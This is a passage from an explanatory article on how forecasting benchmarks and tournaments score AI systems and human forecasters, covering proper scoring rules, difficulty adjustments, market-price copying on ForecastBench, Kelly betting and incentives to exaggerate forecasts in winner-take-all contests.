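However, it penalizes technical failures heavily. Suppose a system would have an average Brier score of 0.08 on market questions, but a server fault leaves 5% of them unanswered. The values filled in for those questions raise its average to about 0.089 and lower its Brier Index by around 1.5 points. For comparison, Cassi's system and the superforecasters were one point apart on market questions in August 2026.

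Organisers can also compare models only on the questions they have all answered. *Handling missing forecasts*, a software tutorial, covers both this filtering and imputation, and warns that simple averages over different sets of questions can mislead. A model may have a legitimate reason for a gap, such as predicting deaths from a disease but not cases. Filtering is fair to such a model, but it discards data and is impossible when forecasters have no questions in common. ForecastBench's current models share no questions with the superforecasters of 2024, so the benchmark adjusts scores for question difficulty instead. A forecaster's own report barely changes the estimate of a question's difficulty, so subtracting it still leaves honest reporting as the best strategy.

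### Weights for related questions

Some questions are nearly the same. If a tournament asks whether a share price will be above each of ten levels on the same day, one surprising result can affect all ten scores. The standard deviation of a forecaster's total score over ten identical questions is ten times that of a single question's score, compared with about three times for ten independent questions. Closely related questions therefore add a lot of luck to the ranking and little evidence of skill.

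Metaculus usually deals with this by changing the weights of highly correlated questions, especially those it publishes as a group. It multiplies each question's peer score by the question's weight before adding up the total. A fixed positive weight does not change the best report, but a developer with a limited research budget has less reason to spend it on a question that counts for a tenth as much as others.

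The organisers need to choose the weights before they know the outcomes. Suppose they halved a question's weight only after a surprising Yes, because the result had upset the ranking too much. A forecaster who expected this and believed the event had a 10% chance would get the best expected score by reporting about 5%.

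## Scores measured against a crowd or a market price

A raw score mixes a forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the questions. A perfect forecaster expects a Baseline score of 0 on a question with a 50% chance and 100 on one that is certain. When the bots' average Baseline score on Metaculus fell in the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus believed the bots had improved and the score had fallen because the questions were more uncertain. Organisers therefore subtract a reference, such as the average score of rival forecasters or the score of a market price.

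### Why subtraction is safe

Subtracting a reference's score from a strictly proper score doesn't change the forecaster's best report, because that report doesn't affect the reference. Suppose the market price implies a 60% chance that OpenAI will file, and the forecaster believes the chance is 70%. Based on the forecaster's belief, the market's expected Brier score is 0.22. Reporting 70% has an expected score of 0.21, which beats the market by 0.01. Reporting 80% only ties with the market, and reporting 90% loses to it by 0.03.

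Dividing by the reference's score can distort forecasts. The Brier skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the reference's. Organisers who calculate it separately for each question divide by 0.16 if OpenAI files and by 0.36 if it does not, so the same error lowers the skill score more if OpenAI files. The forecaster who believes 70% then does best by reporting 84%, and even one who agrees with the market's 60% does best by reporting 77%. The distortion nearly disappears if organisers divide the forecaster's total over hundreds of questions by the market's total, because no single outcome changes the market's total much.

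Subtracting the reference's score also stops being safe if the forecaster can influence the reference. A developer who traded on a thin market and pushed its price from 60% to 40% would raise the market's expected Brier score from 0.22 to 0.30, and so improve their relative score by 0.08. Everyone else who answered that question would gain the same 0.08, so the developer would gain an advantage only over forecasters who had answered other questions.

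### The peer score

If n forecasters answer a question and forecaster i gave probability pᵢ to what happened, the peer score is

100 × (ln pᵢ − (sum of ln pⱼ over the other forecasters) / (n − 1))

This table gives the scores of three forecasters on the OpenAI question.

| Report | Peer score if OpenAI files | Peer score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −22.1 | +49.0 |
| 70% | +1.0 | +5.9 |
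| 80% | +21.1 | −54.9 |

Each column adds up to zero because every forecaster's log score is added once to their own score and subtracted, with a weight of 1/(n − 1), from the score of each of the n − 1 others. Any gain for one forecaster is therefore an equal loss for the others combined.

The reference leaves out the forecaster's own score. With n forecasters, including it would multiply every peer score by (n − 1)/n, or two thirds when n is three, and the best report would stay the same.

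A peer score compares a forecaster with the others in the field, so it is hard to interpret without knowing who they were. In spring 2026, the best of Metaculus's own bots, built on GPT-5.1, averaged 11.3 points against the other Metaculus bots, while GreeneiBot2 averaged 18.9 against the whole tournament. The difference doesn't measure how much better GreeneiBot2 was, because a bot scores higher against weaker rivals.

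The forecaster at 70% in the table gains points whatever happens, as does anyone who copies the average forecast. An older Metaculus score did not reward this kind of copying. It compared each forecast with the median of the others, so in Metaculus's worked example a bot that always repeats the median scores 0 on every question.

### FutureEval's skill score

The FutureEval model leaderboard has to compare models that came out a year or more apart and may have few questions in common. Metaculus estimates one skill score for each model from head-to-head scores, which are 100 times the difference between two models' log scores on questions both answered. Models that share no questions can be compared through other models. If model X beats GPT-4o by 12 points on the questions they share, and model Y beats X by 5 on another set, a reasonable estimate is that Y would beat GPT-4o by 17.

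Metaculus sets GPT-4o's skill to 0 because it had the most forecasts of any bot in early 2025. A skill of 0 therefore means being as skilled as GPT-4o, not guessing at random. Metaculus counts only the forecasts a model makes within a year of its first, since models tend to get worse as their training data ages.

Estimating skill this way doesn't change the incentives, as long as the weight on each comparison depends only on who answered which questions. A model's estimated skill then rises with its own log scores, at a rate fixed before the outcomes are known. Metaculus also runs these models itself with a standard prompt, so nobody can adjust the forecasts before they reach the leaderboard.

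### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

ForecastBench used to rank forecasters by raw Brier scores, which worked while everyone answered the same questions. Bastani and colleagues describe the replacement, in which the organisers estimate each question's difficulty, subtract it from the forecaster's Brier score on that question, and average the results.

For dataset questions they estimate the difficulties with a two-way fixed effects model, which assumes that

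Brier score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + noise

and finds the values that fit best. Suppose model A answered only 2024 questions and averaged 0.10, while model C answered only 2026 questions and averaged 0.15. Model B answered both sets and averaged 0.14 and 0.20. B's scores suggest that the 2026 questions were harder by 0.06. C's 0.15 is then worth 0.09 on the 2024 questions, and C comes out ahead of A.

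The weak point is the assumption that B was equally good both times. If B's knowledge was out of date by 2026 and this caused 0.02 of its decline, the questions were only 0.04 harder. C's adjusted score is then 0.11, and A is ahead. Ageing models in the chain make recent questions look harder than they are, which makes recent systems look too good compared with the superforecasters of 2024. According to Dominus, ForecastBench limits this problem by excluding models from the estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

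Market questions on the main leaderboard need no chain, because each one has a market price. A market question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A forecaster's adjusted score is its average Brier score minus the market's average on the same questions.

On the 57 resolved market questions from their round, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830, and the market had 0.1003. Their adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173, which is negative because they beat the market. The organisers add back the average difficulty of all the market questions to return the result to the usual Brier scale. That average was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026, which gave the superforecasters a score of 0.0596, or 75.6 on the Brier Index.

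The institute used the market's score in full so that a forecaster could rank above the market only by outperforming it. It also tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true order was known. Dominus reports that the difficulty-adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score.

The adjustment still assumes that a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, but Dominus found that it grows with difficulty. When the market's Brier score on a question was 0.1 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.07 higher, so forecasters who happen to get hard questions look better than they should. The superforecasters' questions were not harder by this measure, and correcting for the mix of questions would move their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

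The adjustment can't change the order of forecasters who answered the same questions, because it subtracts the same amount from everyone's score on each question. A model that leads by copying the market price therefore still leads afterward, though people often propose a "market edge" column as a way to reward independent thinking. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, a group that also builds forecasting systems, tested this on 25 ForecastBench rounds. Ranking models by their edge over the market gave the same order as ranking them by Brier score in every round.

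### When the answer was a later price

Many market questions take years to resolve, so in the original design Karger and colleagues gave forecasts provisional scores. Each night until a question resolved, they scored each forecast by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast of the day before. Once the question resolved, they replaced the provisional score with one based on the outcome.

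Under squared error, the best report is the expected value of the number the forecast will be compared with. If that number is a future market price, forecasters should report the price they expect. Suppose a forecaster gives OpenAI a 70% chance, the market says 60%, and the forecaster expects the market to be at 62% when people next look at the leaderboard. Reporting 62% then beats reporting 70% by 0.0064 on average. That is more than half the 0.01 the forecaster would gain on average, once the question resolves, by reporting 70% instead of the market's 60% if 70% is the right probability.

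Karger and colleagues argued that crowd forecasts are a good stand-in for the truth because they move towards it as the resolution date approaches. This is true, and the incentive to match the crowd does no harm to a forecaster who expects the crowd to agree with them soon. But it hurts forecasters who know something the crowd will take a long time to learn, and these are the ones it is most important for a benchmark to identify. A developer who cared only about the final scores could ignore the incentive, but on some questions those scores take years to arrive.

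Another rule in the same design made copying even easier. If a system gave no forecast on a market question, the organisers filled in the crowd's forecast from the due date. They admitted that this might look too generous, but said they didn't want to favour entrants who just collected prices from the market websites. Most entrants would have scored better by leaving every market question blank, if the rules had allowed it.

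ForecastBench seems to have dropped both rules. It now fills gaps with 50%, and Dominus reproduced the superforecasters' published index from resolved questions alone, which would not have been possible if provisional scores still counted.

### What copying the price earns

On its main leaderboard, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from about ten days before forecasts are due. In October 2025, the best language model on market questions was GPT-4.5, then eight months old and ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues looked into why and found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price.

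Copying also hid how fast the models were improving. On market questions, the best models' Brier scores improved by 0.015 a year when the prompt included the price and by 0.036 when it did not.

In August 2026, Dominus used 423,396 resolved market forecasts from 33 rounds to work out how much an entrant earns by copying the market price. Entrants see an older price, but the organisers measure difficulty with the price on the due date, which is more accurate because it includes ten more days of news. On the 3,175 questions where Dominus had both prices, the due-date price had a Brier score of 0.0767, against 0.0843 for the older one.

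A forecaster who submitted the due-date price every time would have an adjusted score of zero and a Brier Index of 72.26. One who submitted the price from the prompt would get 70.93. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below 70.93. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above it, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above it.

ForecastBench's organisers run some models themselves, giving them the same questions with and without the market price. The median index of these models was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Even with the price, they scored nearly three points lower than they would have by repeating it, so their departures from it made their forecasts worse on average.

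Dominus then tested whether each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions differed from the market by more than luck would explain. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, two were significantly better, Cassi's system by 0.022 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). Dominus considers it fair to read these two results without the correction, since other people had singled out both entries beforehand.

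That argument works for the superforecasters, who became the benchmark's human baseline before any of the questions resolved. It is weaker for Cassi, whose system the institute singled out in July because it topped the market ranking. Most of the results behind that ranking must also be in the August test. Picking the best of hundreds of entries and then testing it on the same data overstates its skill, because the selection favors lucky entries.

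Dominus's summary that 442 entries did worse than the price they were shown also overstates the test's result, because the test uses the due-date price, which was not in the prompt. Against the older price in the prompt, fewer entries would be significantly worse, and Cassi's margin would probably be larger. But the institute told Dominus that it considers the due-date price the right standard for this leaderboard, because entrants are allowed to use tools and could look up the latest price. Bastani and colleagues had already pointed out that, for the same reason, copying the price in the prompt is a poor strategy.

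Dominus writes under a pseudonym, and the exact counts come from one person's analysis of the institute's public data. The scoring arithmetic is right, though, and other work supports the main pattern. Karger and colleagues found that the best-scoring language models in the first round all had the crowd's forecast in their prompts. *Frontier LLMs* used 370,972 market forecasts from the same source to measure how much a forecast improves a prediction that already uses the price, which the leaderboard doesn't measure.

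Adding a leading general-purpose model's forecast to the market price improved the log score by about 0.001 per question, and this gain did not grow from the GPT-3.5 generation to the GPT-5 generation. Adding a superforecaster's forecast improved it by about 0.09. If the price gave 60% to what happened, a typical model's forecast would raise that to 60.06%, and a superforecaster's would raise it to about 66%. The superforecasters' figure rests on 23 people and 56 questions from a single round, so its size is uncertain. Systems that outside teams had built with research tools did somewhat better than the plain models, but *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* treats this result as fragile.

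### Why the superforecasters' score fell

The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 on 9 April 2026 to 75.6 on 10 August. They made no new forecasts between those dates, and the outcomes of their old questions hardly changed, with one more question resolving in July.

| | 9 April | 10 August |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Constant added back | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
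| Sum | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index of the due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The constant is the market's average Brier score on all resolved questions. It rose by 37% because the markets had done worse on the newly resolved questions, and as it rose, everyone's index fell. Dominus calculated the April constant backwards from the published index, so the April column can't prove this explanation. The August column is better evidence, because the average of the institute's published difficulty figures (0.076935) nearly equals the constant implied by the leaderboard (0.0768).

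The drift doesn't affect the best report or the ranking of forecasters on any one day, since the same constant goes into every score, but it distorts comparisons between dates. The best AI system had an index of 75.8 in Good Judgment's April post, and the best in August had 76.6, a rise of only 0.8 points. The April leader's adjusted score would have given an index of only about 71.8 in August, so the best AI score improved by nearly 5 points on the August scale.

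### The argument over market questions

The Forecasting Research Institute values market questions because they often require judgement about novel, one-off events, while dataset questions mostly reward looking up data and establishing base rates. For that reason, it drew attention in July to Cassi's lead on market questions. A week later, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the announcement didn't mention copying, and that nobody knew whether the top systems were forecasting independently or repackaging market prices. It also questioned how novel the questions were. One of the institute's examples is whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which a sports database could help to answer.

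Good Judgment offers thinner evidence for its superforecasters. It cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted US interest rate decisions no better than the market and, according to its explanations, relied on market-based trackers. Good Judgment adds that before the September 2025 decision, its superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but their Brier score for that one meeting was only 0.0064 better than that of a market at 92%. It would take a long run of such meetings to show that they knew more than the market.

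Good Judgment has a stronger case about copying, though the fault lies in how people read the scores. If a model is given a price of 60% and has no better information, 60% is its honest forecast. No proper score can penalise that forecast, because proper scores reward the most accurate probability wherever it comes from. The superforecasters used the price too. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Dominus also cautions that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying. For one anonymous entry in the top 30, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price, but a good system working independently would also often be close to it, since half of the market questions have prices within 5 points of 0 or 100%.

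The institute has been open about all of this, and it was the one that reported GPT-4.5's copying. It also runs a second leaderboard for models that don't see the price, though it now plans to retire it. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Dominus suggests drawing a line on the leaderboard at the score for copying, so that readers see 70.93 as the starting point instead of 50. This is a smaller change than a redesign and would answer most of the criticism.

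### Trading profit as a score

In a trading benchmark, a trader who agrees with the market price has no reason to bet and ends with the money they started with.

Profit therefore rewards something different from accuracy, because traders can expect to make money only from information that the market price doesn't already reflect. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* compared PredictIt, a prediction market, with the points system that Metaculus used at the time. Someone who picked random numbers in a thousand PredictIt markets would lose a lot of money, while quick guesses on Metaculus could earn points. Metaculus's founder, Anthony Aguirre, defended this as a deliberate choice, arguing that the platform becomes more useful when more people make predictions.

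What a trader should report to a trading benchmark depends on how the benchmark turns forecasts into bets. Prophet Arena, the benchmark behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, includes a measure that bets one dollar per question on the side that looks underpriced. At a price m, a dollar buys 1/m contracts that each pay a dollar if the event happens. For a forecaster who believes q, the expected profit from betting on Yes is

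q/m − 1

and the profit from betting on No is (1 − q)/(1 − m) − 1. Only one of these can be positive, and it is always the side where the forecaster's belief lies. At a price of 60%, a forecaster who believes 70% expects to make 16.7 cents by betting on Yes. Any report above 60% leads to the same bet, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

Profit and the Brier score can therefore rank forecasters differently. Suppose a market prices many events at 60% when their true chance is 65%.

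| Report | Bet | Expected profit per dollar | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Yes | **+8.3 cents** | 0.343 |
| 59% | No | −12.5 cents | **0.231** |

The first forecaster is off by 34 points and makes money, while the second is off by 6 points and loses money. The second gives better estimates of how likely the events were, but a trader would do better following the first, at least until the market price passed 65%.

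ForecastBench's results imply another disagreement, between accuracy scores and trading profit. A system that copied the market price in its prompt would have a better Brier Index than roughly three quarters of the leaderboard. If it traded at those prices, it would make no profit and would rank behind any less accurate system that made one, even from a single bet.

Betting a fixed dollar amount also gives unlikely events a lot of influence. At a price of 2 cents, a dollar buys 50 contracts and earns $49 if the bet wins, while a winning dollar bet at 60 cents earns 67 cents. One lucky long shot therefore earns more than 70 winning bets at 60 cents combined, so it can take a very long time to separate skill from luck in a ranking by average return.

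### Betting in proportion to confidence

A forecaster's exact probability matters if the size of the bet depends on it. The standard method is the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth. It amounts to spending the entire bankroll on every question, split between Yes and No in proportion to the bettor's probabilities.

Suppose a trader with $10,000 gives OpenAI a 70% chance, and the market price is 60 cents for Yes and 40 cents for No. The trader spends $7,000 on Yes, which buys 11,667 contracts, and $3,000 on No, which buys 7,500. If OpenAI files, the trader has $11,667, and if it doesn't, $7,500. (A Yes and a No together always pay a dollar, so 7,500 pairs of contracts are the same as $7,500 in cash. In practice the trader would just spend $2,500, a quarter of the bankroll, on 4,167 Yes contracts.)

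In general, a trader who reports f multiplies their wealth by f/m if the event happens and by (1 − f)/(1 − m) if it does not. The logarithm of the first is ln f − ln m, which is the trader's log score minus the market's, and the same is true of the second. Over a series of questions, the logarithms add up:

ln(final wealth / starting wealth) = trader's total log score − market's total log score

In the example, the logarithm is 0.154 if OpenAI files and −0.288 if it does not. Multiplying by 100 gives 15.4 and −28.8, the points that the same forecast would earn on Metaculus against a single rival who said 60%. In general, the logarithm of a Kelly bettor's growth in wealth, times 100, equals a peer score with the market as the only opponent.

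Because the trader can't influence the market's score, betting according to their honest probability maximises their expected log wealth. The trader expects this to grow the bankroll by about 0.022 per question on the log scale. A trader who believed 70% but bet as if the chance were 99% would put 97.5% of the bankroll on Yes. Given the trader's actual belief, this bet has a 70% chance of increasing the bankroll by 65% and a 30% chance of losing 97.5% of it. The expected log growth is −0.76, so over a long series of such bets the bankroll would shrink by an average of about 53% per question.

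The equation assumes that the trader pays no fees, can buy any amount at the quoted price, and bets on one question at a time. Real markets charge fees or have a gap between buying and selling prices, a large order moves the price against the buyer, and a trader with $10,000 has to spread it over many open questions at once. The final balance in a contest such as *Prediction Arena* therefore measures forecasting together with the ability to size bets and find sellers. That may be the right thing to measure for someone who wants a trading system, but it makes the balance a poor guide to whose probabilities to believe.

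Benchmarks also publish wealth in dollars rather than log wealth, which brings back the problem with the Brier Index. If every entrant follows the Kelly rule, ranking by either gives the same order. But dollars are a curved function of the log score, so an entrant who wants the highest expected balance should not follow the Kelly rule.

Suppose a trader starts with $10,000 and bets on ten questions like the OpenAI one, resolving one after another, each with a true chance of 70% and a price of 60%. Betting by the Kelly rule gives an expected final balance of about $15,000. Betting the whole balance on Yes each time gives an expected balance of about $46,700, but the trader has a 97.2% chance of losing everything and a 2.8% chance of ending with $1.65 million.

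## When only the top rank counts

Suppose two entrants compete for one prize on a single question, and both believe that OpenAI has a 70% chance of filing. If both report 70%, they tie, and each has a 50% chance of the prize. If one reports 71% instead, that entrant wins whenever OpenAI files, which raises their chance of the prize to 70%. This is true under any strictly proper score, because the higher probability always gets a better score when the event happens. Reporting the extra point worsens the entrant's expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

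The rival can respond with 72%, and each has a reason to keep going higher until both report 100%. Either one who then reported less would win only if OpenAI did not file, which has a 30% chance, so both do better to stay at 100%, where a tie gives each a 50% chance of winning.

Suppose an entrant believes there is a 70% chance that OpenAI will file. If three rivals have already reported 100%, an entrant who does the same has a 25% chance of the prize, because all four tie whatever happens. Any lower report, even 0%, wins outright if OpenAI does not file, which the entrant believes has a 30% chance. The entrant should therefore report 100% against one or two such rivals, but anything lower against three. Because the best report depends on the entrant's beliefs about the rivals as well as about OpenAI, a prize for first place elicits no functional of the event's distribution, even if the underlying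 score is proper.

Forecasters can gain by misreporting even when their beliefs differ. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) consider two forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, and so expects to win 20% of the time. If the first forecaster instead reports anything above 90% while the other stays honest, that expectation rises to 80%.

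Forecasts of quantities have the same problem. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a question on which the experts' predictions cluster together but the outcome usually lands far to one side or the other. An expert who predicts a value just above or just below all the others wins almost half the time, however many rivals there are.

As the number of entrants grows, their reports split between the two extremes. If ten entrants all believe 70%, it is an equilibrium for seven to report 100% and three to report 0%, meaning that no entrant can gain by changing strategy alone. The winner is one of those who guessed right, and each entrant has a 10% chance of winning. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that when there are enough forecasters and they all share the same beliefs, every report in equilibrium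 is 0 or 1. The share of forecasters who choose each outcome is close to that outcome's probability, so the average report is a good forecast even though no individual report is.

The proof that such an arrangement exists requires at least 2^(m+1) entrants in a contest with m questions. The 274 bots in the summer 2026 FutureEval tournament would be enough for seven questions, but 297 questions would require more entrants than there are atoms in the observable universe.

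### A bonus for beating the other forecaster

Most forecasters care about their score as well as their rank. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models two forecasters who each report a probability for the same event. Each forecaster's payoff combines a proper score with a bonus for beating the other, with a parameter setting the bonus's weight. In this model, a forecaster who cares about winning should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1, even when the rival reports honestly.

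A simplified version shows how the mixture works. Suppose the forecaster believes p and reports f, and the rival's report is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the event happens, the forecaster wins when the rival's report is below f, which has probability f. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster wins with probability 1 − f. The chance of winning is

p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

This is exactly one minus the expected absolute error, so a forecaster who cares only about winning should report 0% or 100%. Now let the bonus have weight w and the Brier score have weight 1 − w. The best report is

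f = p + w × (2p − 1) / (2 × (1 − w))

or 0% or 100% if the formula goes past those limits.

| Weight on winning | Best report for a belief of 70% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.6 or more | 100% |

Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that exaggeration makes a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident, and that a reader who knows about the competition can correct for it. In the simplified version with a weight of 0.5, the reader can convert a report of 90% back to 70%, the rate at which those events happen. But every belief above 75% is reported as 100%, so the reader can't tell a belief of 76% from one of 99%.

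Some contestants do this deliberately. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the results of a US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues argue that organisers then don't get honest forecasts, and that contestants spend effort on predicting one another that they could have spent on predicting the events.

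### Why luck favours the inaccurate

Exaggerating lowers a forecaster's expected score but makes the score more variable, and a weaker entrant may need the variability. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives an example with 100 questions, each of which has a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster reports 50% every time and always gets a total Brier score of exactly 25. The table compares this with two forecasters who move away from 50% in a random direction on each question. (A tie counts as half a win.)

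| Reports | Expected total | Chance of beating the perfect forecaster | Chance of a total below 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 25 | – | 0 |
| 40% or 60% | 26 | 16% | 1 in 62,000 |
| 30% or 70% | 29 | 2% | 1 in 4,900 |

Against one perfect rival, the milder guesser has the better chance of winning. With 300 entrants, Aldous expects a winning total of around 23, where neither guesser has an advantage. Adding more entrants lowers the expected winning total, which favors the wilder guesser, who is about 13 times as likely as the milder one to get below 22.

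Aldous then simulated a tournament of 300 honest contestants and 100 questions, with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. In a contest between two of them, someone with a typical error of 10 points beat someone with 15 points 78% of the time. But the winner of the whole tournament was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

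The best contestants lost because their forecasts were nearly identical, so they all got nearly the same score and were effectively a single entry. Contestants with errors of around 10 points erred in different directions, and a few happened to err towards the outcomes. When Aldous made the whole field less accurate, better forecasters soon became more likely to win than worse ones, but the very best still won less often than one might expect.

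The simulation shows that a contest can reward variability even when every entrant is honest. Entrants who notice this have a reason to add variability on purpose. The simulation's result depends on contestants making independent errors. Aldous regards this assumption as the model's most serious flaw, since people who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction.

### The last question

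A contest with two entrants and one question left shows what the leader and the trailing entrant should each do. The leader is ahead by 0.08 in total Brier score, and both believe the event has a 70% chance of happening.

| Trailing entrant reports | Leader reports | Trailing entrant's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 100% | 72% | 0% |
| 50% | 72% | 30% |

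If both entrants honestly report 70% on the last question, they get the same score and the leader wins. If the trailing entrant instead reports 100% and the event happens, its Brier score is 0 and the leader's is 0.09, a difference just large enough to overturn the lead. Reporting 100% worsens the trailing entrant's expected score by 0.09 but raises its chance of first place from zero to 70%.

The leader can stop this by hedging slightly towards the rival's 100%. If the leader reports 72% and the event happens, their Brier score is 0.0784 and they stay ahead. The trailing entrant can then win only by betting that the event won't happen, which has a 30% chance. Moving two percentage points away from an honest report raises the leader's worst-case chance of winning from 30% to 70% and worsens their expected score by 0.0004. A leader who was ahead by more than 0.25 could report 50% and be certain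 of winning, because a 50% forecast can never score more than 0.25 worse than a rival's.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes doing this in a football prediction contest at the University of York's mathematics department during the 2010 World Cup. MacKay was ahead of the head of department with a few games to go, and submitted much more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. These probabilities turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' odds, which the head of department had been submitting all along. MacKay won by 0.002 in average Brier score, about a tenth of the margin he considers good evidence of greater skill.

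The department later switched to the log score, which gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to the actual outcome. Some players still put all their probability on one outcome towards the end of a tournament and finished with a score of minus infinity. For a player who cares only about coming first, losing by an infinite margin is no worse than losing narrowly. MacKay concludes that to get honest forecasts, everyone must submit all their forecasts in advance.

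### Do many questions restore honesty?

Skill wins out over luck as questions accumulate, so the usual reply is that these tricks matter only in short contests. MacKay compares a perfect forecaster with one whose probabilities are typically off by 10 points, on events with chances near 50%. The weaker forecaster has about a 16% chance of coming out ahead after 100 questions and about 2% after 400. If the better forecaster nearly always wins, misreporting seems pointless.

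Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that this doesn't follow. In their model, a coin flip sets each event's chance to either p or 1 − p, with p below one half. One informed forecaster knows the true chance of every event. The rivals know only this setup, so they believe every event has a 50% chance. The lowest total Brier score wins, and each forecaster wants only to win. We can label the likelier outcome of each event Yes, so p = 0.3 means that every event has a 70% chance of Yes.

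With one question and one rival, the informed forecaster reports 100% in equilibrium, and the rival picks 0% or 100% at random. The informed forecaster wins with probability 3/4 − p/2 and the rival with probability 1/4 + p/2, or 60% and 40% when p is 0.3. If both were honest, the informed forecaster would win 70% of the time and the rival 30%, so the rival gains 10 points by guessing. If the informed forecaster honestly reported 70% while the rival guessed, each would win half the time, so the informed forecaster has to exaggerate too. With nine guessing rivals, the informed forecaster wins only 14% of the time, and each rival wins nearly 10%.

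With two questions and one rival, an informed forecaster who knows that each event has a 60% chance reports 50% on both questions 37.5% of the time. Otherwise they report 100% on one question, chosen at random, and 50% on the other, so they never report 60%.

Nobody has worked out the equilibrium for larger numbers of questions, but Monroe and colleagues prove that it can't be close to honest. Suppose there are m questions and the rivals report 50% on all of them, which gives each rival a total of m/4. If the informed forecaster reports f on every question and k of the events happen, their total is

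k × (1 − f)² + (m − k) × f²

This is lower than m/4 when k/m is greater than (f + 0.5)/2, the midpoint between the report and 50%. An honest forecaster who reports 70% therefore needs more than 60% of the events to happen to beat the rivals, while one who hedges halfway towards them and reports 60% needs more than 55%.

| Chance of each event | Report | Events needed out of 32 | Chance of winning |
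|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% (honest) | 20 | 86.7% |
| 70% | 60% (hedged) | 18 | 96.7% |
| 90% | 90% (honest) | 23 | 99.92% |
| 90% | 70% (hedged) | 20 | 99.9995% |

The proof shows that, for a belief of 70%, a report of 60% never loses a contest that an honest report would have won, and it wins some that the honest report would have lost. If at least 60% of the events happen, the hedged forecaster beats all the rivals. If fewer happen, the hedged report has a better total score than the honest one, because 60% was closer to what occurred. Choosing 60%, halfway between 50% and 70%, also leaves a margin for rivals whose reports are only roughly 50%.

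Monroe and colleagues illustrate the theorem with events that have a 90% chance, which is equivalent by symmetry to p = 0.1. They state that with 32 or more questions, moving every report by 20 percentage points is strictly better than any strategy that stays within 0.04 of honesty on average. The conditions printed in the paper would require about 1.3 million questions for this result, because those conditions include a margin that makes the advantage strict. Without the margin, the same argument shows that moving the reports does at least as well as those strategies for any number of questions.

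Adding questions reduces the benefit of deviating from an honest report, but not the size of the best deviation. Over 297 questions, an honest forecaster who knew that each event had a 70% chance would beat the 50% forecasters more than 99.9% of the time, so hedging could raise the chance of winning by less than 0.1 percentage points. The popular belief is wrong about the best report, but roughly right that a forecaster with a big advantage loses almost nothing by being honest.

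### When two rivals are nearly honest

However, Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will both report almost honestly if each is sufficiently uncertain about the outcomes and the other's reports, and if neither expects to be far ahead or far behind. In practice, this means each believes their chance of winning is between about 20% and 80%.

Honest reporting is nearly optimal when evenly matched forecasters compete on many questions, because one question can move the total score only slightly. If two such forecasters' predictions typically differ by 10 percentage points on each of 300 questions, the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of up to 1.7. Changes in the total that are small compared with that spread affect the chance of winning almost linearly, and a linear rescaling of a proper score doesn't change the best report. For example, a forecaster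 who believes 70% but reports 100% on one question worsens their expected score by 0.09 and lowers their chance of winning by about 2 percentage points.

The guaranteed limit on the distance between report and belief shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes 16 times as many questions. The guarantee's conditions can also stop holding in a long contest, because a slightly better forecaster's advantage accumulates until the other has no realistic chance of winning.

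In the longer version of their paper, Monroe and colleagues consider contests with more than two contestants. They expect real contests to have a group of good forecasters followed by a long tail of weaker ones. Each good forecaster then has to beat the best score among all the others, which is much harder than beating one equal, so even the good ones have a reason to exaggerate. They also conjecture that the best forecaster would still usually win. Neither claim has a proof.

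### How well this fits AI leaderboards

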